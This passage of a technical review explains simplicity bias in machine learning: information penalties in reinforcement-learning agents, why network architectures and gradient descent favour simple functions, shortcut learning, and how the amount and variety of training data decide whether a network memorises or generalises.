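Here α is the learning rate, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose β is 1 and the agent moves up on 25% of all steps. In a state where it moves up 90% of the time, the penalty for moving up is ln(0.9/0.25) = 1.28, while in a state where it moves up 25% of the time, the penalty is zero. Since Q(s′,a′) includes the penalties of later steps, the agent also has a reason to avoid states that require precise control.

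MI-SARSA only approximates the optimal policy. The agent chooses actions by softmax with a fixed temperature τ, which sets how randomly it acts, and *p(a)* influences its choices only through the learned values. In a one-step task, the action probabilities would settle in proportion to p(a)^(β/(β+τ)) × exp(reward/(β+τ)), which is close to the ideal formula only if τ is small compared with β.

Wu and Sims tested the agent in two small gridworlds. One is an 8 × 8 frozen lake, where the reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a hole and −1 for each step. The other is a 4 × 12 grid with a cliff along one edge, where the reward is −1 for each step and −100 for stepping into the cliff. They varied β from 0 to 5 and averaged the results over 50 random seeds, training each agent for 1,000 episodes and testing it for another 100. In both worlds, reward rose with policy complexity,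 which is how much the policy depends on the state, as the theory predicts.

As the penalty for using information increased, the agent began to act nearly the same way across most of the grid. It continued to adapt its actions to the state near the holes and the goal of the frozen lake, and along the narrow safe path above the cliff. High stakes had the same effect in the two-state example, where a rare state keeps its own response if a mistake there is serious enough. The resulting heuristic is a default with exceptions where mistakes are most serious.

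Wu and Sims also turn the penalty into a reaction time, by adding a constant to the divergence between the policy in a state and the agent's overall action frequencies. The predicted times are therefore longest near the hazards. Wu and Sims chose the formula's two constants arbitrarily and did not fit the formula to human data. Lai and Gershman measured people's response times, and those with more complex policies were slower in all three tasks, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. This supports the general idea that more complex policies take longer to carry out, but it doesn't test the formula's predictions for each state.

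In a last experiment, Wu and Sims changed the environment every 100 episodes, for 20 environments in a row. The holes in the frozen lake moved, and three monsters appeared in new places near the cliff. Wu and Sims compared the average return in the first 20 episodes after a switch with that in the last 20 before it. With a low β, the return dropped sharply at each switch, because the agent had fitted its policy to the old layout. With a higher β, it dropped less, but it was also lower before the switch. That lower starting point explains some of the apparent robustness, and a smaller drop does not mean that the compressed agent scored higher after the switch. At the highest values of β, the return even rose at a switch, which Wu and Sims attribute to agents that were still learning when the environment changed.

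### Penalising sequences of actions

A penalty on single actions does not account for patterns over time. Suppose a walker strictly alternates between its left and right legs. Each leg moves half the time, and the state determines which one moves next, so the penalty is 1 bit per step. But the last few steps are enough to predict the next one, so the penalty would be almost zero if it depended on how predictable each action is from the previous actions.

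*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) introduces two agents built on this principle. Both extend soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that is commonly used to control simulated bodies and rewards some randomness in the agent's actions. The first agent, SPAC, trains a second network to predict each action from the previous ones. SPAC loses reward when its policy, which sees the state, gives the chosen action a higher probability than the second network does. The second agent, LZ-SAC, uses LZ4, a file-compression program that replaces repeated data with a reference to an earlier copy. LZ-SAC loses reward according to how much each new action lengthens the compressed file.

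A navigation task shows how penalizing action sequences differs from penalizing single actions. The shortest path to the goal is a staircase that alternates between up and right. An agent with a penalty on single actions preferred to go all the way up and then all the way right. Both agents with a penalty on sequences preferred the staircase, because a repeating pattern incurs little penalty for them even if it uses two actions equally often.

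Saanum and colleagues then trained their agents on eight simulated control tasks, with five seeds each. LZ-SAC learned faster than plain SAC in most of them, often finished with a higher score, and otherwise matched it. SPAC compressed its behaviour more, holding some joints at a constant value and switching others between two extremes, which left fewer joints to control. In the hopping, running and walking tasks this reduced its score to about 75% of LZ-SAC's, but in five of the eight tasks it earned the most reward per bit of information.

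LZ-SAC remained sensitive to disturbances despite the penalty. With noise added to its observations, it scored higher than the other agents at every noise level, but its score fell to 28% of the noise-free value, compared with 30% for SAC. A test without observations gave clearer evidence that the agent's performance depended partly on rhythm. After 15 normal actions, the agent stopped using the state and took actions that were likely under the sequence predictor. In running and walking tasks, even continuations based on LZ4 produced much more reward than actions drawn without regard to the past.

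What counts as simple here depends on the predictor. Saanum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful predictor could learn to predict elaborate sequences, so the penalty would no longer favour simple ones. They suggest also penalising the predictor's description length, which would combine this penalty with the one on the learner.

### Paying only for what the agent could not predict

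Predictability can also reduce how much an agent needs to observe. In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) trained one network to summarise each observation and another to predict the next summary from the current summary and action. The penalty is β times the difference between the log-probability of the summary given the observation and its log-probability according to the prediction. In effect, the agent is penalised only for using information it had not predicted. Training adjusts β until the total difference stays within a set limit.

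The refund makes a large difference when information is scarce. On a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, the method, RPC, scored 3,562. A recurrent network with a similar limit scored 1,978, and methods that compress each observation separately scored about 530.

The information penalty also gives the agent a reason to seek out predictable situations. In a driving simulation that rewarded speed, agents with tight limits on information overtook fewer cars. When they had to stay in their lane, they left a larger gap to the car ahead. The number of bits used per observation rose when another car was within 15 metres, and the compressed policy avoided this by staying more than 30 metres behind. The resulting heuristic is something like "keep your distance". It came from the information penalty, since the reward was only for driving fast without crashing.

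A policy that uses less information from its observations should lose less reward when they are missing or wrong. As expected, RPC's policies kept more of their reward when Eysenbach and colleagues removed observations, made a simulated body heavier or reduced friction. A policy limited to *C* nats per episode is also guaranteed to lose at most R√(C/2) when it acts on predictions alone, where *R* is the highest possible return. This bound is informative only if *C* is below 2, and a policy that uses 0.3 bits per observation reaches 2 nats after about ten observations. Eysenbach and colleagues say RPC's main limitation is lower reward on the training task, which they consider probably unavoidable.

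### Harder control tasks

These methods can sharply reduce reward on harder problems. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) compared them on six movement tasks with 20 seeds each. On a humanoid walking task with 21 action values to set at every step, plain SAC scored 317, RPC 53 and LZ-SAC 1. On a simulated humanoid robot with 19 action values, the scores were 85, 26 and 5. LZ-SAC's average was below SAC's in all six tasks, though the margins of error overlap on the four simpler bodies. Three of those tasks also appear in Saanum and colleagues' experiments, where LZ-SAC at least matched SAC, so the earlier advantage may depend on the settings or on the small number of seeds. You, Wang and Liu developed a competing method and tuned its penalty on the same tasks.

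That competing method had the highest average score on all six, including 479 on the humanoid, but its penalty is different. It penalises how unpredictable an action remains once the states and the previous action are known. The table shows the size of each penalty, in bits per action, for four simple behaviours, assuming every predictor is as accurate as possible.

| Behaviour | Single actions (MI-SARSA) | Action sequences (SPAC) | Unpredicted observations (RPC) | Actions given the states (You and colleagues) |
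| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always move right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate left and right, as the state indicates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy a random left-or-right signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip a coin and ignore the state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three penalties discourage an agent from reacting to unpredictable events, which a humanoid must do to recover its balance. The penalty used by You and colleagues discourages only randomness, so a consistent policy isn't penalized even if it responds to every detail of the state. Its success is therefore evidence that consistent behaviour helps, not that using less information does. Wu and Sims's gridworlds are far too small to settle that second question, and Wu and Sims name larger and partly hidden environments as the next test.

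## Why networks prefer simple functions without an explicit penalty

Networks often learn simple rules even when the training objective doesn't penalise complexity. This simplicity bias has two separate sources. First, the architecture maps far more of the possible weight settings to simple functions than to complex ones. Second, gradient descent fits simple rules before complex ones, and sometimes never learns the complex ones.

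### Most settings of the weights give simple functions

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) estimated what share of these settings produces each function. Their network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units and could express almost all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw produced.

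A few functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. On the curve fitted to the results, the most common function accounts for about 1% of all draws, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less frequent.

The researchers measured complexity by writing each function's answers as a string of 128 zeros and ones and applying *Lempel-Ziv* compression, which builds the string in pieces from left to right and can copy anything already in it. The score is the number of pieces, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by 7 (log₂ 128). A single-cue rule that repeats the last input gives the string 010101…, which takes three pieces (0, then 1, then a copy that runs to the end) and scores 21. A string with no pattern scores well over 100. Every function that came up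 often had a low score.

The bits-back argument makes the connection to description length exact. Suppose the prior is the distribution of the random weights, and training can end at any weights that produce the function *f*. The description length of *f* is then log₂(1/P(f)), where P(f) is the share of random draws that produce *f*. A function produced by 1% of draws takes 6.6 bits, and one with a share of 10⁻³⁰ takes about 100 bits. Complex functions are rare because they need precisely adjusted weights.

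In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether the bias seen in random draws also affects trained networks. They varied the strength of the bias in ten-layer tanh networks by changing the spread of the initial weights, since a wider spread weakens the bias. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors. About 2 × 10¹⁹ different functions fit those 64 inputs perfectly. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors on the other 64 inputs than the weakly biased ones, which usually settled on functions more complex than the target. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

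The bias has to be strong to offset the number of complex functions, which grows as 2^K with complexity *K*. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of each individual function falls roughly as 2^−K. The two trends cancel, so all levels of complexity are about equally likely before training. Mingard and colleagues estimated that even in the most weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But complex functions still dominated the random draws because there are so many more of them.

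The researchers then multiplied the probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training data. The result was close to the range of complexity they found in trained networks. The architecture's bias therefore acts much like an explicit penalty on complexity. If gradient descent finds functions about as often as random search would, the most likely result is the function with the lowest value of *K* plus the total training error in bits across all examples. This is the general cost formula with β = 1, and a weaker bias corresponds to a lower β. Because the errors add up over examples and *K* does not, more data allows more complex functions.

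The evidence for larger networks is less direct. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), Mingard and colleagues showed that networks with a weaker bias made more errors, but they could not calculate the predicted distribution.

### The activation function changes the bias

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the *activation function*. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) compared the functions computed by networks with random weights and different activation functions. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine curves, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. One reason is that doubling a ReLU's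 input only doubles its output, while doubling a tanh's input makes its gentle slope more like an abrupt step.

Layer normalisation and residual connections, both standard in language models, keep complexity low, while multiplying internal values together, as attention does, raises it. Even before training, GPT-2, a 2019 language model, generated fairly compressible sequences, and replacing its activation function changed how compressible they were.

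The difference between activation functions persists after training. In one of Teney and colleagues' tasks, a network reads several whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the correct answer depends on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the answer alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks fit the training examples in every version but answered new cases correctly only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers had tuned the scale of the activation function's input.

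A later study, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), searched for the best activation function for each task. It represented the function as a curve of about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, then repeatedly trained new networks with the current curve and adjusted the curve to reduce errors on held-out data. For image classification this gained almost nothing, and a search that started from a ReLU ended with a slightly smoothed ReLU. The learned curves helped much more when the network had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a category. Across 16 tabular datasets, they closed the gap between ReLU networks and decision trees. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned curve reached high accuracy on new cases about ten times faster. Where the learned curves helped, the networks generally computed more complex functions.

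These networks were small, and the learned curves received extra tuning on each task, which may explain part of the improvement. But curves learned for one arithmetic task also helped on many others.

### Gradient descent fits simple rules first

The second source of simplicity bias already appears in a weighted combination of features. Suppose that the features average zero and are uncorrelated, that the ideal weight of feature *i* is wᵢ*, and that the loss is half the squared error. On average, a step of gradient descent changes the weight by

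Δwᵢ = ηλᵢ(wᵢ* − wᵢ)

where η is the step size and λᵢ is the variance of the feature, a measure of how widely its values spread. Every step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. A weight that starts at zero therefore reaches

wᵢ = wᵢ* [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^t]

after *t* steps. With a step size of 0.1, a feature with a variance of 4 has 99% of its ideal weight after 10 steps. A feature with a variance of 0.25 has 22% by then and needs 182 steps to reach 99%. The ideal weight does not affect these percentages, so a useful feature that varies little still takes a long time.

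When features are correlated, the same rule applies to combinations of them. Suppose three features each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.6. The direction in which all three rise together has a variance of 2.2, while the directions in which they differ have a variance of 0.4. Gradient descent therefore learns the features' shared weight 5.5 times faster than it learns the differences between their weights. A learner that stops early gives the three features nearly equal weights, much as the equal-weighting rule does.

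Networks with hidden layers can represent much more than weighted sums, but they tend to begin with something close to one. The standard early evidence comes from Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, where SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. They trained image classifiers without weight decay or other explicit penalties and compared them with linear classifiers, using the quantity

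I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

Here F is the network's answer, L is the linear classifier's answer, and Y is the correct answer. The first term is the information F gives about Y, and the second is the information F still adds about Y once L is known. The difference is the part that the linear classifier explains.

In one task, which divided CIFAR-10's ten categories into two groups of five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information when the network first matched the classifier's performance. An equally informative random classifier would have explained 31%. As training continued, the network learned more, but the part that the linear classifier explained did not shrink noticeably, so the early rule remained part of the later function. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) recounts a similar finding by Rahaman and colleagues that networks learn slowly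 varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

An early rule can make later ones easier to learn. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) describes training as a series of plateaus, with the network learning the next part of the function between them. For yes-or-no inputs, the difficulty depends on the *leap*, the largest number of new inputs that the network has to combine at once. The product of three inputs has a leap of 3. Adding the first input and the product of the first two as separate terms reduces the leap to 1, because each term then introduces only one new input. The paper conjectures that the leap determines how steeply training time grows with the total number of inputs, and proves a version of this for a restricted class of functions.

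People also start with simple rules. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to classify eight bees that differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on one feature did better than chance but got some bees wrong. Both people and networks with one hidden layer of 20 units learned the bees that fit such a rule faster than the exceptions. A function's *sensitivity* at a given input is the number of single-feature changes that would alter the answer, so it is always 1 for a rule based on one feature. Sensitivity rose with training in both people and networks.

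Twenty people mastered a version of the task in which any of the three features could serve as the simple rule. The more they had relied on a feature during learning, the more they relied on it later, when the researchers hid one of the other features. The researchers did not run this test on the networks. Similar learning curves are also weak evidence that people and networks learn by the same mechanism.

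### How an early rule can block a later one

With squared error and an answer that depends on every feature, the slow features eventually catch up. They may never catch up if a fast feature is enough to classify the training examples. With the logarithmic loss, the size of the gradient that one example contributes to a weight is (1 − *p*) times the feature's value, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. When a fast feature raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the other features learn from that example fifty times more slowly.

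Suppose two features always point to the correct answer in training, but one has values of ±3 and the other ±1. If both weights start at zero, they grow in the ratio 3 to 1, so the features contribute to the model's weighted sum in the ratio 9 to 1. When the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, the larger feature contributes 4.14 and the smaller one 0.46. If the two features disagree in a test, the sum is 3.68 in favor of the larger feature's answer, and the model gives that answer a probability of 97.5%.

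*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* and described a version in which frequent features prevent the network from learning rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and changes of optimiser or architecture did not make it learn the curved boundary.

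Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks can rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones entirely. They ranked features by the number of straight pieces that the decision boundary needs. A linear feature needs one piece, and a feature whose values form five bands of alternating classes needs four. In one dataset, a linear feature and 49 five-band features each predicted the answer perfectly, but the trained networks used only the linear one. Randomising its values reduced accuracy to 50%, while randomising the other 49 features made no difference. Networks trained on images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck similarly relied on the digit.

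Networks still chose the linear feature when it was less predictive than the banded features. In one dataset, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of examples, so any rule based on it could reach at most 95% accuracy, while the banded features allowed 100%. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even when conditions stay the same after training.

These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that researchers resorted to such data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. Later results also suggest that the outcome is less inevitable than it first appeared. Teney and colleagues (2025) used similar collages and found that ReLU networks did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks relied more on the photographs when they used an activation function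 learned from data in which only the photograph was informative, but with enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the digits.

### Easy to extract or good at predicting

In the example with values of ±3 and ±1, both features are linear, and the model prefers one because it is larger. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the answer, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data from two features and mixed both into 100 input numbers. The core feature was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was right at most that often, but they multiplied it by a larger factor to make it more available. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier.

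When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the larger one. They also relied too heavily on a shortcut that was 64 times as large and right 85% of the time, and deeper networks relied on it more. Linear models had little of this bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. The linear model in the earlier example differs because it could classify every training example correctly, so its learning nearly stopped before the smaller feature caught up. The classes overlap in Hermann and colleagues' data, so a linear model still makes some errors, which probably keep it learning until its weights are close to ideal.

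Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule for very wide networks with one ReLU layer. The feature with the larger product *a* × μ has more influence, where *a* is the factor that multiplies the feature and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in units of the spread within a class. Features that are right 90% and 85% of the time have μ = 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive one has more influence once its *a* is more than 1.24 times the other's. The derivation assumes a small spread within each class, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

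The background of a photograph is available in this sense because it covers a large area. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds, the networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and the background suggested different labels.

In practice, availability and predictivity are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) used trained models to measure the availability of shortcuts, and found that shortcuts were more available when they correlated more strongly with the correct label. It also equates shortcuts in linear networks with the directions those networks learn fastest, which fits the variance calculation.

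### Different meanings of "simple"

A common objection is that "simple" is too vague to explain anything. Researchers have measured simplicity by compressibility, frequency, sensitivity and the number of straight pieces in a boundary, and these measures can disagree. The table applies two of these measures to functions of seven yes-or-no inputs.

| Function | Lempel-Ziv score | Average sensitivity |
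| --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer every time | 7 | 0 |
| Single-cue rule | 21 or 28 | 1 |
| Equal-weighting rule (majority of the inputs) | 70 | 2.2 |
| Parity (whether the number of ones is odd) | 91 | 7 |
| Typical random function | over 100 | about 3.5 |

Low frequency and low sensitivity are the same thing for Boolean functions. Any Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities of groups of inputs, and the frequency of each term is the size of its group. The average frequency, weighted by each term's squared coefficient, equals the average sensitivity. With continuous inputs, the two are related but not identical.

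The measures also tend to be correlated across the functions that random networks produce. Valle Pérez and colleagues found this for compressibility, sensitivity and the length of the shortest logical formula. Teney and colleagues found the same for compressibility, frequency and the order of the polynomials needed to approximate a function. They also saw differences between activation functions that none of their measures captured.

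The complexity measures clearly disagree about parity. It takes one line to describe, but changing any single input changes the answer, so it is more sensitive than a random function. Lempel-Ziv compression detects only part of the pattern and gives parity a fairly high complexity score. The tasks with remainders also have a short rule and a rapidly alternating answer. ReLU networks failed on the versions that alternate faster, which suggests that they are biased more towards low frequency than towards short descriptions.

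The opposite case is a function that gives the same answer for all but eight scattered inputs. Its average sensitivity is at most 0.88, lower than that of a single-cue rule. But specifying the eight exceptions takes about 40 bits, while naming one of seven features takes about 3. A bias towards low sensitivity therefore does little to stop a network from memorising a few exceptions.

The choice of measure affects which heuristic counts as simpler. In the film example, the equal-weighting rule took slightly fewer bits to write down than the single-cue rule, but its function is more complex by both measures in the table. None of these measures accounts for how large a feature is in the input, which determined the outcome in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. They also differ from measures based on the space of weights, such as the local learning coefficient.

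Simplicity can also refer to the mechanism a task requires. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) compares the strings ab, abab, ababab with the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb. Both patterns have descriptions of similar length, but only the second requires counting. The study meta-trained recurrent networks on 5,000 artificial languages, with either mostly short or mostly long descriptions. Both groups of networks then learned new languages from little data about equally well, which suggests that meta-training had not instilled a preference for short descriptions. Meta-training on a single language could help as much as training on all 5,000 if that language required a useful mechanism such as counting.

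## How the amount and variety of data change the chosen strategy

The rule a network learns depends on the amount and variety of its training data as well as on its bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues' sum of complexity and total error implies that more data allows more complex functions. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning to predict how much data a network needs to switch from one rule to another.

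### When a longer rule is worth its bits

Marty and colleagues start from a *two-part code*. As in the bits-back argument, a sender gives a receiver the right answers by describing a rule and then correcting its predictions. If the rule gave the right answer a probability of *p*, the correction takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. When the answers are partly random, some of these bits are unavoidable whatever the rule, so they don't affect the choice. What matters is the excess loss, which is how many more bits per example a rule needs than the best possible one:

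total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × excess loss per example

Here N is the number of training examples. Dividing every term by N gives the general formula with β = 1/N, so ten times as much data has the same effect as cutting the weight on complexity to a tenth.

Suppose three rules are available. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.5 bits per example. A robust rule, which keeps working when conditions change, takes 600 bits and has an excess loss of 0.1. An elaborate rule takes 3,000 bits and has no excess loss, because it also infers which environment each example comes from. An environment is a source of data with its own peculiarities, such as one hospital or one camera.

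| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Elaborate rule | Lowest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 350 | 650 | 3,000 | Shortcut |
| 5,000 | 2,600 | 1,100 | 3,000 | Robust rule |
| 50,000 | 25,100 | 5,600 | 3,000 | Elaborate rule |

The number of examples at which one rule overtakes another is the difference in their description lengths divided by the difference in their excess losses. The robust rule overtakes the shortcut at 500/0.4 = 1,250 examples, and the elaborate rule overtakes the robust one at 2,400/0.1 = 24,000.

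More data therefore helps at first, because the shortcut's errors add up until they outweigh the robust rule's extra 500 bits. Past 24,000 examples, more data does harm if conditions later change. Clues to the environment improve predictions in training, because the network can use them to interpret other features. In a new environment those clues may be missing or misleading, and the elaborate rule that relies on them can fail where the robust one would have worked. A test on fresh examples from the old environments would not reveal the problem, because the elaborate rule predicts those best.

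If the robust rule takes too many bits to describe, there is no amount of data at which it is the best choice. If it took 2,500 bits instead of 600, it would need 6,000 examples to overtake the shortcut, but the elaborate rule would already have overtaken the shortcut at 5,800. As the data grew, the network would switch directly from the shortcut to the elaborate rule, and both are fragile. With very little data, describing any rule takes more bits than it saves. If the answers are an even mix of yes and no, sending each one directly takes 1 bit, which adds up to fewer bits than using the shortcut when there are fewer than 200 examples. Marty and colleagues therefore regard memorising a handful of examples as the rational solution.

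Marty and colleagues also suggest that this is one reason pretraining helps. A network that has already learned about shapes from other data needs fewer additional bits for a rule that uses them. If pretraining cut the robust rule from 600 bits to 300, it would overtake the shortcut at 500 examples instead of 1,250. If pretraining also cut the elaborate rule to 1,500 bits, that rule would take over at 12,000 examples, half as many as before. They did not test this part of the argument.

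### Digits, colours and watermarks

The experiments use a version of Colored MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with added colour. The network must decide whether a digit is at least 5. Each image comes from one of two environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed. Some images also have a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge. Each environment has its own bank of random watermark patterns.

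The first experiment had no watermarks, and 75% of the images came from one environment. Colour therefore gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. In the second experiment, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels and coloured the digits according to the flipped labels, which limited any rule based on shape to 85% accuracy. Each environment had its own 50 watermarks, so a network that memorised the environment for each of the 100 watermarks could use colour to get every answer right.

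To predict where the crossovers would be, Marty and colleagues needed a description length for each rule. They estimated it with *prequential coding*, which measures how quickly a network learns the rule. They shuffled every feature except the one of interest, so that only that feature was informative. They then trained a new network on a few examples, used it to predict the next block, added that block to the training data and repeated this with a fresh network.

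For example, suppose an untrained network needs 1 bit for each of the first 100 answers. After training on those, it needs 0.6 bits for each of the next 100, then 0.3 for each of the next 200 and 0.15 for each of the 400 after that. With plenty of data, it settles at 0.1. The bits above this final level add up to 90 + 50 + 40 + 20 = 200, which is the estimated length of the rule. These extra bits are counted as the bits used to send the trained network, because the receiver can run the same training on the answers already received and so ends up with a copy of the network as well as the answers.

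The candidates also included partly learned versions of each rule. A crude reading of the digits' shapes, for instance, takes fewer bits than a precise one but predicts less well.

They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on datasets of different sizes. To find which feature each network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. In the first experiment, shuffling the colours would reduce the accuracy of a network that used only colour from 75% to about 50%, while shuffling the shapes would have no effect. The observed crossover is the dataset size at which the drop for one feature overtakes the drop for the other.

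The networks switched features at roughly the dataset sizes the theory predicted. In the first experiment, they switched from colour to shape as the dataset grew. In the second, they relied on shape most at intermediate sizes, then switched to the watermarks. Marty and colleagues also varied how reliable the features were and how many watermarks the network had to memorise. The networks switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and needed more data to switch away from shape when there were more watermarks. Across all these settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the networks switched was 0.976. The predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee.

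The networks did not switch as sharply as the theory predicts. Near a crossover, they used both features, whereas each candidate in the calculation used only one kind of rule. Prequential coding also defines a simple rule as one that this type of network learns quickly, so the test is less independent than it looks. The experiment shows that the speed at which networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they use when several are available, but not that the chosen rule is simple by a measure that doesn't depend on the learner.

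If the second crossover occurs in practice, limiting training data could keep a network using the robust rule. Marty and colleagues describe this as a form of regularisation. But a developer would need to know roughly where the crossover is, and could calculate this only if they already suspected the watermark.

### Two ways to use the examples in a prompt

Adding more kinds of task to the training data can keep a network on a simple rule for longer, which is the opposite of the effect of adding more examples. The evidence comes from *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, which a network gains through meta-learning. Researchers have studied this ability mostly in transformers, the architecture behind language models.

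Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on many small linear regression problems. As in Binz and colleagues' experiments, each task had its own hidden weights, but here the weights came from a fixed pool drawn before training. With few tasks in the pool, the network worked out which of them it was facing. Above a certain number of tasks, called the *task-diversity threshold*, it could also solve tasks from outside the pool. Kirsch and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect in image classification.

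*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the two behaviours as predictors. The *memorising predictor* assumes that the current task is one of those in the training pool. The *generalising predictor* assumes only that the task comes from the same distribution as the pool. Both use the examples in the prompt, so "memorising" here means storing the tasks rather than individual sequences.

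Suppose that the training pool consists of two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 20%, and the rest are blue. After three red balls and one blue ball, the network has to predict the next colour. The memorising predictor calculates that these draws are about eleven times as likely from the first urn, and gives red a probability of 84%. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour and gives red (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 67%. For these two urns, the memorising predictor is better. But if the balls come from a new urn and 50 of the first 100 are red, the memorising predictor treats it as the 20% urn and still gives red a probability of 20%, while the generalising predictor gives it 50%.

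Wurgaft and colleagues studied three families of tasks, each with its own version of the two predictors.

| Task family | What the network sees | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balls and urns | Draws from one urn | Averages the contents of the known urns, weighted by how well they fit the draws | Counts the balls of each kind, plus one |
| Linear regression | Inputs with noisy outputs | Averages the known formulas, weighted by how well they fit | Fits a new formula to the examples, with a penalty on large weights |
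| Classification | Labelled items, then a noisy copy of one of them | Recalls the item's label from training | Copies the labels of similar items in the sequence |

The generalising predictor is a heuristic in the sense used here because it ignores which tasks were in the training pool. Unlike the colour shortcut, it works better than the alternative when conditions change.

### Why variety delays memorising

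A memorising predictor must store every task, which here means every urn, so its description grows with the number of urns. With eight kinds of ball and eight bits per number, each urn takes 56 bits, so 4 urns take 224 bits and 4,096 urns take about 229,000. The generalising predictor uses the same counting rule however many urns there are. Memorising is also less useful when there are many urns, because for almost any sequence, some of them will fit about as well as the best new estimate would.

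Wurgaft and colleagues combine these two effects in a formula for the odds of memorising (M) against generalising (G) after N training steps:

ln(odds of M against G) = γN^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^ρ − K_G^ρ)

L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and K is its description length. The factor γN^(1−α) is the effective amount of data. It grows more slowly than N because networks use examples less efficiently than an ideal learner would. The exponent ρ converts description length into a penalty that suits the transformer. The formula is another version of the two-part code, which weighs lower loss on the data against shorter description length, but here the network's output is a mixture of both predictors, weighted by these odds.

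Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5 and γ is 1, that memorising saves 0.1 units of loss per sequence, and that the complexity term is 100. After 10,000 steps, the log-odds of memorising are 100 × 0.1 − 100 = −90, so the network generalises. After a million steps, they are zero, and the two predictors have equal weight. With 10% more training, memorising has a weight of about 99%. Researchers call this change *transient generalisation*, in which the network first learns a rule that works on new tasks and later shifts to memorising. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples first and generalises much later.

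If a larger pool doubles the complexity term to 200 and halves the saving in loss to 0.05, the crossover comes after 16 million steps instead of one million. If training stops before that, the network appears to have crossed a task-diversity threshold, although under the formula it would still memorise if trained for long enough.

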